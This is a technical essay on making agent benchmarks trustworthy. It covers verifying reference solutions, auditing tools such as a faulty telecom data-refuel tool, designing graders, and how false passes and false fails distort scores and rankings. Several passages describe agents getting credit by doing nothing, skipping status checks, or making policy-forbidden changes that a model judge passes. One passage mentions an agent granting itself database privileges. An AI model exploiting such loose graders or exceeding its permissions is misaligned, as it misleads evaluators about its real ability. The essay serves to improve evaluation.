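Even if every value has a source, the agent may lack the evidence to choose the right ones. If no tool showed the coupon terms, the agent could find A and D but would have no reason to spend 30 more on D than on C. A stronger test is to compute the answer again using only the agent's tools. A script can search each category, collect every page of results, read the coupon terms and list the possible carts. If D is missing from the search results, the script returns B + C at 950 instead of the stored 900. This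 test works when the tools can list every option. If the agent can only search a large catalog by keyword, the script may miss products that a better search would find.

### What a replay proves

The designer should run the fourth check from the agent's account, because a developer's account often has more rights. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) show how much this difference can matter. They replayed the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under restrictions modeled on corporate security policies. The restrictions allowed network connections only to listed addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

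Of the 89 reference solutions, 50 still passed. Davidovich and colleagues wrote new solutions that obeyed the restrictions for 32 of the other tasks. The remaining 7 were impossible because each required something the policy forbids. If they had treated every failed replay as proof of an impossible task, they would have discarded 39 tasks instead of 7.

*What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) tested the same distinction on 16 tasks small enough for a program to search every route. Each task had a main route and an approved backup, such as a second way to make a payment. The researchers made six versions of each task and replayed the main route in all 96.

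| Version | Replay succeeded | Still a valid version of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Harmless note added | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Main route disabled | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Main route renamed | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Accepted outcomes widened | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

A successful replay shows that at least one route to the stored result exists, but not that the result is what the user asked for, as the last row illustrates. A failed replay shows only that one route is broken. Shahriyar and colleagues chose how many versions of each kind to make, so the totals don't indicate how often replays mislead in practice.

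Proving that a task has no solution is harder. Some benchmarks include impossible tasks to test whether agents recognize them. Sun and colleagues point out that such a task must lack something necessary that the agent cannot recover from the context or the remaining tools. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) makes tasks impossible by removing the tools they appear to depend on. Human reviewers confirmed that more than 94% of 283 sampled tasks were impossible, but an agent may have had another way to solve the few others.

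Running agents on a task also provides evidence about whether their tools are sufficient. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, counts a task as solvable if at least one of nine runs passes. All 114 telecom tasks met this standard in English, and between 94.7% and 99.1% did in translation. One pass is good evidence that the tools are sufficient, unless the grader was wrong to accept it. If all nine runs fail, the task may be impossible or just hard.

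A reference solution can help to settle whether an unsolved task is hard or impossible. *AgentRewind* (2026) reran the reference solutions to all 82 of its tasks in fresh copies of the environment, and every one met all the criteria. Agents solved at least 79 of the tasks under some method of running them, and the reference solutions show that the few that remain are possible, though hard. However, a working script doesn't prove that the instruction gives an agent enough information to write one.

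### How GISAgentBench built its references

Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied most of these checks in *GISAgentBench*, a set of 349 tasks that involve analyzing maps and other spatial data. They adapted the tasks from questions on the forum GIS Stack Exchange and moved each to new data so that the published answers would not help. One simple task is to find the borough for each address in a list of New York addresses. Agents can use only a fixed set of 128 tools and must deliver a file in a given format.

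The researchers gave the author of the reference solutions, the model Claude Fable 5, more freedom than the agents have.

1. The model works out what the result should be, with direct access to the data and permission to write any Python code.
2. It writes a reference solution that uses only the agents' 128 tools.
3. A program compares the argument names with the tools' signatures and checks that every intermediate file a step needs comes from an earlier step. If the check fails, a repair stage may correct names, arguments or the order of steps, but may not change the task.
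4. An executor runs the sequence and rejects any function outside the 128. If the resulting file has the required format, it becomes the ground truth.
5. Three experts trace each reference solution step by step and inspect the intermediate results.

Direct access helps the author find the right answer, but the file that agents have to match is produced with the agents' tools. The stored result therefore can't contain anything that only free-form Python could produce. If the tools can't support a task as written, the task is dropped rather than changed to fit them.

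The automatic checks confirm that a sequence runs, but not that it computes the right thing. In the expert review, Pothuri and colleagues found several kinds of errors in sequences that had run successfully and produced plausible files:

- a formula that used a column no earlier step had created, so that the results were all zero or empty;
- areas and distances in degrees of latitude and longitude instead of meters;
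- slopes computed from an elevation map whose horizontal positions were in degrees;
- a required column whose name the request never mentioned;
- rows matched to their neighbors, or cut off at the end;
- shapes measured before a step that repaired them, instead of after.

Once a designer knows to look for them, a program could catch some of these errors, such as an entirely empty column. Catching the errors in units requires someone who understands what the numbers mean. The experts were among the paper's authors, so their review was thorough but not independent.

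### The call limit and the tasks that every model failed

The table gives the results from July 2026. Each model tried each task once. A task counts as solved only if the file matches the stored one within a small tolerance.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average calls per task | Calls that returned an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | 25.5 | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5% | 15.8 | 3.1% |
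| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.5% | 28.5 | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 13.6 | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8% | 22.4 | 12.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.3% | 22.1 | 9.5% |

Pothuri and colleagues left out Claude Fable 5 because it had written the reference solutions, so these scores don't show what the strongest models of the time could do.

The reference solutions use between 2 and 43 calls, with an average of 11.7, and agents may make at most 50. This limit is generous for a typical task, but the longest leaves only seven spare calls. An agent needs spare calls to find out a file's columns and coordinate system, and to recover from errors. The harness also cuts each result at 4,000 characters, so an agent may have to make another, narrower request.

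The averages suggest roughly how many calls an agent needs. GPT-5.4 made 1.16 times as many calls as the average reference solution, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 2.4 times as many. At those ratios, a task with a 43-call reference would take GPT-5.4 about 50 calls and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 105. The ratios may differ on long tasks, and some agents use fewer calls than the reference. On a task that counts destinations within a mile of each starting point, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 9 calls where the reference used 11. A designer can test whether the call limit matters by doubling it and rerunning the failed attempts on long tasks.

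Pothuri and colleagues also classified the causes of 1,381 failed runs, allowing more than one cause for each. The most common was a missing operation, in 28.3% of the runs. In 190 runs (13.8%), every model had failed the same task in a similar way, which the researchers take as a sign that the task may be at fault. If six models each contributed one run per task, those 190 runs come from about 32 tasks, or 9% of the benchmark.

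When six models all fail a task, the task may be broken or the models may all lack the same skill. A successful run of the reference solution doesn't show which is true, because the solution's own output is the ground truth. AgentRewind's replays are more informative because each task has a separate list of criteria that the reference could have failed.

Two of the published examples suggest what may go wrong. In one, the agent had to turn a land-cover image of part of the Netherlands into polygons in a specified coordinate system. All six models failed. In the run described, Claude Opus 4.6 made a real mistake by never converting the coordinates. But the request doesn't specify whether to convert the image before drawing the polygons or convert the polygons afterward. Converting an image resamples its pixels, so the two orders can give different shapes, and an agent that converted the polygons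 afterward could fail without breaking any stated rule.

The other task asked for one point inside each neighborhood in the San Francisco Bay Area, with its coordinates in a specified system. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose its points before converting the map, whereas the reference solution converted the map first. The agent's points also lay inside the neighborhoods, but they differed from the stored points, and the run received a closeness score of zero. The fault seems to lie more with the task, which has many right answers, and the grader, which compares answers with only one of them, though Pothuri and colleagues present it as the agent's error. The tools all worked and could produce the reference answer, but the request didn't distinguish that answer from the other right ones.

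### Do the tools match their descriptions?

The checks so far assume that each tool works as described, but one tool in the telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* will carry out an action that its description forbids. This mismatch exists even though a program builds those tasks from reusable parts so that they are solvable, and SEATauBench found a successful run for every English one.

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang found this fault in their audit, *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (September 2026). They turn a tool's description into an executable contract, a list of conditions that a program can test. The conditions cover what must be true before the call, what the call should change, what it should leave alone, which arguments should affect the result, and which message signals success. Each condition cites the text it comes from or is marked as the auditor's assumption.

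The test of a tool has four steps.

1. A person or a language model reads the description and writes the clauses.
2. A program looks through a fresh copy of the environment for suitable test values. Some satisfy the tool's conditions and some violate them. The program also prepares sets of calls that differ in only one argument.
3. For each test, the program saves the state of the environment, calls the tool, saves the state again and compares the change with the clauses.
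4. A person reads the tool's code to confirm any mismatch.

Bellibatlu and colleagues define six classes of defects. The examples in the table come from the shop.

| Defect | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success but makes none of the promised changes | The tool reports that it applied the coupon, but the total stays at 1,000 |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts although a stated condition is false | The coupon takes 100 off a cart that costs 970 |
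| Ignored argument | An argument that should matter has no effect | The cart holds size 9 shoes whatever size the agent requests |
| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the promised changes but not others | Removing the shoes leaves their price in the total |
| Invariant break | A permitted series of calls violates a rule that should always hold | Adding and removing an item leaves a negative quantity |
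| Reset leak | Resetting the environment doesn't restore its starting state | A coupon used in one attempt is still marked as used in the next |

The coupon without a working threshold shows how such a defect can make the answer key wrong. With the coupon, A + C would cost 870, less than the stored optimum of 900. An agent that tried the coupon on each cart would find the cheapest cart the shop sells and fail the task.

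### Refueling a suspended line

The faulty telecom tool, `refuel_data`, adds mobile data to a customer's phone line for a fee. According to its description, it checks that the line is active and that the customer owns it. The developers had disabled the check that the line is active, though its code is still in the file.

The audit program found a customer with a suspended line and tried to add 40 gigabytes of data. The tool added the data, created a draft bill for $80 and reported success, when it should have returned an error and changed nothing.

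Replaying the reference solutions wouldn't have exposed this, because they use the tool only on active lines. Bellibatlu and colleagues took the reference calls from 1,120 tasks that use the tool and changed each sequence to suspend the line just before the purchase and restore it just after. With the original tool, all 1,120 attempts passed, even though the tool's description forbids such a purchase. After the researchers repaired the tool, the purchase failed and so did every attempt.

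The researchers built the paths to trigger the defect, so these results don't show that 1,120 published verdicts are wrong. The tasks are also close variants of one another, and they come from the full file of 2,285 generated telecom tasks, of which the benchmark's standard evaluation uses about 114. We don't know how often agents try to refuel a suspended line. A designer should still fix the tool, since an agent that skips the status check can get the same score as one that performs it.

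### Medical records that never change

The other main example is more serious because it affects how the benchmark grades half of its tasks. MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated patient record system. Of its 300 tasks, 150 require only looking up information and 150 require an action, such as ordering a test or recording a measurement.

When an agent sends a request to change a record, the harness checks the request's format and replies that it accepted and executed the request, but it never changes the record. The grader searches the trajectory for this reply and checks the contents of the agent's request. It uses only the trajectory for 60 of the action tasks. For the other 90, it also looks at the stored records, but not to check whether the change took place.

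The score on action tasks therefore measures whether the agent composed the right request. Checking the request is a reasonable way to test this useful skill, but it doesn't show that an agent can update a record and confirm the result. A careful agent that reads the record back will find its change missing and may resend the request or report a problem. Tasks in which a later step depends on an earlier change can't work at all.

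The original MedAgentBench paper gives action scores for 12 models, the highest being 71.33%. The best overall score, which combines action and lookup tasks, was 69.67%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 in January 2025. None of the 12 models changed any records.

### When a simplification is harmless

MedAgentBench describes this design choice, but the agent doesn't see the paper, and nothing in its prompt or tool descriptions mentions that changes are not saved. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose treating a simplification as harmless only if the benchmark discloses it to the agent, and a comment in the code or a line in a log file doesn't count as disclosure.

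The researchers apply the rule to a flight tool in τ²-bench that cancels reservations without making the seats available again. The developers knew this and had the program log a note about it, but the agent never receives that note. The researchers still count this as a defect, but they leave it out of their headline findings because the agent sees no text indicating that the seats will be released.

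Under this rule, developers can fix either the code or the description. MedAgentBench could save the changes, or it could reply that it accepted the request without saving them. The second fix would take only a few words and would stop misleading the agent, but the benchmark still wouldn't test whether agents can change records.

The rule can also count a simplification as a fault when it has no effect on scores. If every attempt starts from a fresh database and no task involves booking a released seat, the missing seats may never affect a score. Treating undisclosed simplifications as faults is still sensible, because a designer can't foresee everything an agent will try. But the designer should consider which tasks each one could affect when deciding which to fix first.

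### What the audit found and what it missed

Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 34 tools that are supposed to change something, across four benchmarks. They confirmed seven defects in the tools, plus the problem with MedAgentBench's grader. They chose some of the benchmarks because they already knew of defects in them, so these numbers don't show how common such defects are.

The evidence is better for AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents' resistance to malicious instructions, because the researchers then tested all 25 of its state-changing tools. At least five didn't match their descriptions. The car-rental tool leaves the end time out of the stored booking but includes it in the confirmation message. Another tool is supposed to cancel an event and remove it from the calendar, but the tools that list events still return it. No AgentDojo task uses the car-rental tool, so that defect doesn't currently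 affect any scores.

The testing program contributed little to these discoveries. The researchers found seven of the eight original faults by reading the code and the eighth with a simple scanner. In a later test of 12 AgentDojo tools, the program found one defect that nobody had suspected: canceled events stay on the calendar.

It also missed most of the faults that the researchers planted in real tools. Of 51 faults, it detected 11 and missed 33, and the other 7 tests produced an error or no usable result. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a clause that covered the fault, but none of the test calls made the tool behave differently. Some of those faults may have had no effect. Better test values might have caught more of them, but writing more clauses would not have helped much.

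The program couldn't test 96 of 180 clauses in τ²-bench, compared with 11 of 60 for the first seven AgentDojo tools, because it couldn't bring the environment into the necessary state. A tool that passes the audit may therefore still have defects, especially if its arguments are hard to generate automatically. Three AgentDojo tools couldn't be scored because the program crashed when an argument was a list.

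False alarms were less of a problem. In tests with planted faults, in real tools and in a small practice environment, all 25 faults that the program flagged were genuine. But when the researchers tried five harmless cases that resembled defects, it flagged two. In one, the program set a reservation's number of bags to its existing value. Nothing changed, so the program reported that the tool was ignoring the argument.

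For a benchmark with a few dozen tools, reading the code is probably the best first step. The scanner is a useful supplement because it needs no contract and doesn't execute any code. It looks for five patterns, including disabled checks, arguments that appear only in a confirmation message, and functions that return a fixed success message. It flagged 14 of the 17 places where the researchers confirmed a defect and raised 9 false alarms. The researchers designed several of the patterns around defects they already knew about, so it may do worse on unfamiliar code.

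The designer can then write a few tests by hand for each tool the tasks depend on, choosing values an automatic search is likely to miss. For the shop's coupon tool, the tests would cover orders of 999 and 1,000, an expired code and a second use of the same code. After each call, the test should read the total from the database and compare it with the total the tool reported to the agent.

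## Writing a grader that accepts right results and rejects wrong ones

An agent with working tools can fill the cart with A and D for 900, but the grader still has to accept that result. Agents word their replies differently, add products in different orders and leave different traces in the database. The grader has to ignore those differences and still reject a cart that only resembles the right one. Every common design accepts some wrong results and rejects some right ones, and the table gives examples from the shop.

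| What the grader checks | A wrong attempt it accepts | A right attempt it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is exactly "A + D, 900" | The agent writes this but leaves the cart empty | The agent writes "D + A, 900" |
| The reply contains "900" | "Nothing costs 900, so I chose B + C" | "Nine hundred" |
| The whole database matches a stored copy | The cart is right, but the agent tells the user it costs 1,000 | The cart is right but has a different timestamp |
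| The cart contains A and D | The agent also deletes the user's saved address | With jacket B at 550, the cart holds B and C, also for 900 |
| The total is within 10% of 900 | The cart holds B and C, at 950 | The agent reports the right total in another currency |
| The calls match the reference sequence | The calls match, but the coupon call returned an error | The agent adds the shoes before the jacket |
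| The recomputed total is 900 | The cart holds two pairs of shoes C, at 450 each | The cart costs 850 because the answer script missed a discount |

A grader can check the right data but compare it incorrectly. If it treats carts as ordered lists, it rejects D + A, so it should compare products and quantities regardless of order. If it compares only the totals, it accepts any wrong cart that costs 900, including the one with two pairs of shoes and no jacket.

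### Matching text

An exact comparison works only if the agent writes the answer in the form the designer expected, and instructions often don't specify that form. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of why agents fail, reports a manual check of 20 randomly chosen environments, six of which had a wrong expected value or an unclear output format. Some graders compared the output byte by byte, including spacing around separators and key order, although the instructions specified neither.

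A grader that searches the reply for the expected text allows for extra words but ignores their meaning. Zhu and colleagues recommend that such a grader handle negation and that the expected text be hard to guess. The grader also has to reject a reply that lists every possible answer. In τ-bench, 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks use text copied from the database as the expected answer, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them.

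Text searches are just as weak at grading code. Zhang and colleagues describe a survival-analysis task in Agents' Last Exam whose grader looks for five text patterns in the agent's script but never runs it. A single line of code that has no effect can satisfy the patterns. The grader passed a solution that replaced the survival times with random numbers.

A designer can avoid much of this by giving the agent a tool for submitting its answer, with a separate field for each value. The grader can then read the total as a number, without having to find it in a sentence.

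### Comparing the state before and after

If the task changes records, the grader should check the records. Comparing the whole final database with a stored copy catches every unintended change, but it also fails correct attempts over details such as the time of an order. Checking only the cart avoids those false failures but misses damage elsewhere. For example, it would pass an agent that bought the right jacket and shoes but also cancelled an older order.

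*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) combines the two approaches in a benchmark of 224 office tasks on copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Its grader checks the changes between two snapshots.

1. It saves the database before the agent starts and again after the agent stops.
2. It matches records by their identifiers and lists those that the agent added, deleted or changed.
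3. It checks that the list includes every required change, the right number of times.
4. It ignores fields that the designer has named as harmless, such as the time of the last update.
5. If any change remains unexplained, the attempt fails.

In the shop, the required changes are one A and one D added to the cart and one coupon marked as used. An attempt would fail if the agent placed an order and then canceled it, because the canceled order would remain on the list. An agent that added shoes C by mistake and then removed them would pass, because the two actions leave no net change.

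The fifth step can cause false fails. If the shop keeps a list of recently viewed products, every agent that searches for jackets will change it, so the designer has to exclude that list. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a similar grader and a test for finding some of the fields to exclude, the ones that vary on their own. Five fresh copies of the environment went through the same actions, and only the timestamps differed. This test can't find the list of viewed products, which depends on what the agent does, so the designer should also try a few harmless extra searches.

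Rules for permitted changes should identify records by a value that doesn't change, such as an order number. Suppose a rule instead allows changes to orders whose status is "pending", and the task is to cancel one of them. After the agent cancels it, the status is "canceled", so the rule no longer matches and the grader reports the required change as damage.

The snapshots should cover more than the obvious tables. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) includes user permissions and settings such as how long the system keeps data, because an agent can do harm by granting itself a privilege without touching any customer records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records of 507 business tasks with a stored state and checks for duplicates, such as a second support ticket for the same complaint.

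A grader that compares only summary figures can miss errors that comparing individual records would catch. Zhang and colleagues found one in Agents' Last Exam that compares five aggregate counts after the agent moves a set of transactions into a new database. It gives full marks even if the agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer", because the counts stay the same.

Checks that locate a value by its position on a web page can stop working when the page changes. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. This lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points.

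### How close a number has to be

A tolerance should be wider than any harmless difference, such as rounding, and narrower than the gap to the nearest wrong answer. In the shop, that gap is the margin of 50. A tolerance of 5% accepts totals from 855 to 945, so only A + D passes. A tolerance of 10% accepts totals from 810 to 990, so all four carts pass.

Percentages fail when the right answer is zero or close to it. If a taxpayer owes nothing, 5% of the answer is also nothing, and the grader rejects a result of 0.01. The usual remedy is to set two limits, one absolute and one relative, and accept a difference no greater than the larger of them:

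|submitted − correct| ≤ max(absolute limit, relative limit × |correct|).

Counts and identifiers need no tolerance. An agent that reports 101 late deliveries when there were 100 has made a mistake, even though it is only 1% off.

Code should check whether a number is within tolerance, because model judges do this unreliably. The MCP-Atlas judge is instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the stored value. When Zhang and colleagues tested it, it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 of 500 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

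### Matching calls and recomputing the objective

A grader that compares the agent's calls with a reference sequence will reject agents that reach the same result by another route. Pysklo and colleagues add that a matching sequence doesn't prove that the intended change took place. A few rules do concern the calls themselves. For example, if the agent must ask the user before it cancels an order, the grader can check that the question came before the cancellation and ignore the sequence of everything else.

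A grader can also recompute the objective, as ERP-Bench's does, and accept any solution that meets every requirement and achieves the best possible value. This approach would suit some of the map tasks in GISAgentBench, where many right answers differ from the stored one.

If a result is better than the stored optimum, either the grader fails to check a requirement or the designer missed a solution. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench despite finding a better solution for the user than the expected one. Designers will find these errors sooner if the grader flags such attempts for a person to review.

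A grader for the shop could combine these checks.

```
items   = products in the cart, with quantities, in any order
total   = price of items, recomputed from the frozen prices and coupon terms
changes = differences between the shop before and after,
          without timestamps and viewing history

if items is not one jacket and one pair of shoes: fail
if either rating is not above the minimum: fail
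if the coupon is not applied to the cart: fail
if any change is unrelated to this cart and its coupon: fail
if total < 900: set aside for review
if total > 900: fail
otherwise: pass
```

The grader doesn't hard-code A or D, so it would also accept B + C if a price change made that cart cost 900. It doesn't use the agent's reply either, so if the user also asked for the total, the designer would have to add a check on a submitted number.

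### An audit of 496 verdicts

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues measured how often official graders disagree with experts. Three experts spent 89 hours reviewing one attempt at each of 496 tasks from four tool-use benchmarks. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Agent | Tasks | Disagreements | Share |
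|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Database comparison and checks on the reply | Kimi-K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge with a list of facts | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Code that compares calls and simulated state | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Neither code nor model judges did consistently better. A benchmark graded mainly by code had the lowest error rate and one graded by a judge had the highest, but the judge in MCP-Atlas disagreed with the experts less often than the code in BFCL did. LiveMCPBench's judge writes new criteria each time it grades a task, which helps explain why its score also varies widely between runs.

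Only one agent attempted each benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 for τ²-Bench and MiniMax-M2.7 for the rest. A grader's error rate depends on the attempts it grades. For example, an agent that always follows the expected route will rarely reveal that a grader rejects other routes. Some of the difference between the benchmarks may therefore come from the agents.

Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. The grader marked the agent as failing on 25 of them, 20 because the simulated state didn't match the stored one. In some of those 20, the agent had left out a required action. Others failed because of differences in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request.

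Of the 11 disagreements in τ²-Bench, 8 were false fails and 3 were false passes. In one false fail, a user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, so the agent answered $708. It had made all five expected calls, and the database matched the stored state. The grader failed the attempt because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included reservations the user had asked to cancel. A more flexible text search would not have helped, because the stored number was wrong.

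In one of the false passes, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool. The attempt passed because the stored final state matched the starting state and the grader didn't check for a return. An agent that did nothing would have left the database in the same state.

Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in 24 of the 146 airline and banking tasks they tested in τ²-Bench. In 23 of the 24, the grader didn't check the reply either, so an agent that did nothing got full marks. On another 33 tasks, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing, but it accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On average, it rejected only 53% of such attempts on those tasks.

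If refusing is the right response, the grader needs evidence that the agent understood why. It can check that the agent looked up the relevant reservation and gave the right reason. The designer can also pair the task with a nearly identical one in which the request is allowed, and give credit only if the agent gets both right, so that an agent that refuses everything gets no credit.

### Auditing only the failures

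Dong and colleagues audited 150 fail verdicts from computer-use benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong. They sampled only recorded failures, so the audit doesn't measure false passes. OSWorld checks the final state of a virtual machine, and 8 of its 57 recorded failures were correct attempts, mostly ones where the agent reached a valid result that the check didn't allow for. In VisualWebArena, 3 of 23 recorded failures were false. AssistantBench had no confirmed false fails, but 5 of its 23 failures came from broken tasks, such as searches that ended at a page asking the agent to prove it was human.

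Two language models labeled every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every case on which the models disagreed. The 15.3% is a rough estimate, because the share of wrong verdicts among those 104 ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of labels. Labelers also need good records to find wrong verdicts. Without screenshots, one of the models found 8 false fails instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

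### Tool-Veritas

Vaghasiya and colleagues also built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which divides grading between code and a model judge. After each turn of the conversation, code checks required facts about the environment, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains the new event. If any check fails, the task fails. The judge assesses only what code can't check, such as whether the agent explained its actions clearly, and can't overrule a failed check. When a tool call returns an error, the agent may correct it within a limited number of attempts, and the benchmark records whether the agent succeeded the first time or after a correction.

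Six models attempted 70 tasks each, and the grader's verdicts agreed with the experts' on 401 of 420 attempts, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, the grader failed an attempt that the experts passed. The judge rejected only 2 of the 348 attempts that passed every code check, so at least 17 of these false fails came from code checks that were too strict.

The 95.5% agreement isn't directly comparable with the 80% in BFCL, because the tasks and most of the models are different. Agreement also depends on the mix of right and wrong attempts. The experts judged 365 of the 420 Tool-Veritas attempts successful, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time, more often than BFCL's grader did. Only 55 attempts were wrong, 29 of them by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, so there were few chances to observe a false pass. A fair comparison would run both kinds of grader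 on the same attempts.

### A judge that agrees with itself

For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (November 2026), Im had agents using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini produce 2,160 customer-service conversations on 90 τ²-Bench tasks. Im then scored every conversation in several ways, including the benchmark's comparison of final states and a GPT-4.1 mini judge that read the transcript.

The judge graded each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the state comparison on only 56.2% of the conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that the state comparison failed. A judge's consistency is therefore almost no evidence that its verdicts are right. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found the same with smaller judges. LLaMA-3-8B repeated its rating 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 92.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's ratings correlated better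 with human ratings.

To find out which method was wrong when they disagreed, a colleague and I labeled 120 of the conversations by hand. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the airline's or shop's policy prohibited, such as canceling a reservation that didn't qualify. The state comparison failed all 11, and the judge passed them all. Adding the policy document to the judge's prompt made no difference. With the full transcript instead of a shortened one, the judge still passed 10.

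Im also tried a simple check that the database changed if the task called for a change and stayed the same if it didn't. This caught all 11 prohibited changes without calling a model. However, it doesn't check whether a change was correct, so it missed 25 conversations in which the agent was supposed to change something but got the content or timing wrong.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11. When it also had the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct. Adding one document to the prompt can make a lenient judge harsh, so the designer has to test the judge in the exact configuration the benchmark will use.

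A judge that reads only the transcript also can't see the state in which the agent left the computer. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, gave the judging model tools to inspect it after the agent had stopped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 55.9% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks itself, but with these tools it judged 83.1% of attempts correctly, which still left about one verdict in six wrong.

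Such figures are usually calculated as if the official grader were correct, which can make a judge look worse than it is. In a similar experiment with OSWorld, *VeriCUA* (2026) counted 28 apparent false passes by its model-based checker. In about 18 of them, the official grader had rejected correct work.

### How grading errors change a score

Suppose an agent really completes a share p of its tasks. The grader accepts a wrong attempt with probability a, the false-pass rate, and rejects a right one with probability b, the false-fail rate. Of the right attempts, a share 1 − b pass. Of the wrong ones, a share a pass. The score that the benchmark reports is therefore

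observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same equation in the terms used for medical tests, where 1 − b is the sensitivity and 1 − a is the specificity.

If a grader has a false-pass rate of 5% and a false-fail rate of 10%, an agent with a true score of 60% gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56%, and an agent with a true score of 50% gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the agents shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, where a is the false-pass rate and b is the false-fail rate.

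The same grader can also make scores too high. With these rates, the errors cancel at a true score of one third, since a/(a + b) = 5/15. Below that, there are so many wrong attempts that false passes outnumber false fails, and an agent with a true score of 10% appears to have 13.5%. Above it, false fails outnumber false passes. An agent with a true score of 95% appears to have about 86%, and two thirds of its recorded failures are right attempts. Reviewing failures by hand is most useful at such high scores. Princeton HAL's page on *CORE-Bench Hard*, a benchmark of reproducing scientific results, gives an example. The project declared the benchmark solved after a new harness improved the results of Claude Opus 4.5 and manual scoring corrected a few grading errors.

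Im's hand labels show how much the two rates can differ between graders. After weighting the 120 conversations to represent all 2,160, Im estimates that the agents handled about 57% of the requests correctly. The table gives the rates a and b, calculated from the errors Im reports.

| Grader | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State comparison | 16% | 20% | 53% |
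| Judge, GPT-4.1 mini | 92% | 3% | 95% |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 30% | 23% | 57% |
| Check for whether a change occurred | 50% | 3% | 77% |

GPT-5.6 Sol misjudges about a quarter of the conversations but still gets exactly the right average score, because its false passes and false fails happen to cancel out. An accurate average therefore doesn't show that a grader judges individual conversations correctly. Another agent may make a different mix of mistakes, and then the grader's errors would no longer cancel out.

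The false-fail rate b also differs from the share of recorded failures that are false, which Dong and colleagues measured at 10.7% in their sample. If the grader makes no false passes, that share means it rejects about 3% of right attempts by an agent that scores 80%. For an agent that scores 20%, it rejects about 30%, because there are many more failures and far fewer right attempts.

### When errors reverse a ranking

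If a and b are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, the better agent still gets the higher expected score. If the rates differ between agents, the worse agent can score higher. Suppose the grader compares carts as ordered lists, and the agent with a true score of 60% often adds the shoes first. Its false-fail rate rises from 10% to 25%, so its observed score falls to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47%. The agent with a true score of 50% stays at 47.5% and moves ahead.

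False passes can also put a weaker agent ahead of a stronger one. If the weaker agent tends to produce the kind of wrong result that the grader accepts, and its false-pass rate is 25%, it scores 57.5% and beats the stronger agent's 56%.

In a mild case from the Tool-Veritas results, false fails alone turned two ties between models into gaps of about six percentage points. The experts passed 66 of 70 attempts each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, but the benchmark passed 66 and 62. The experts passed 64 each for GLM-5 and GPT-4o mini, but the benchmark passed 62 and 58.

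In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) found a much larger distortion in an October 2026 study based on τ-bench. To compute the expected final state, the benchmark's grader resets the database and runs the reference solution, but it doesn't restore the agent's version afterward. The benchmark's own program is unaffected because it reads the verdict only once. Chen's harness graded each attempt a second time after the conversation had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result, so the grader compared that result with itself.

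Chen replayed the recorded calls from 4,320 attempts in a clean database and corrected the verdicts. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

| Agent | Before correction | After correction | Implied false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 85% |
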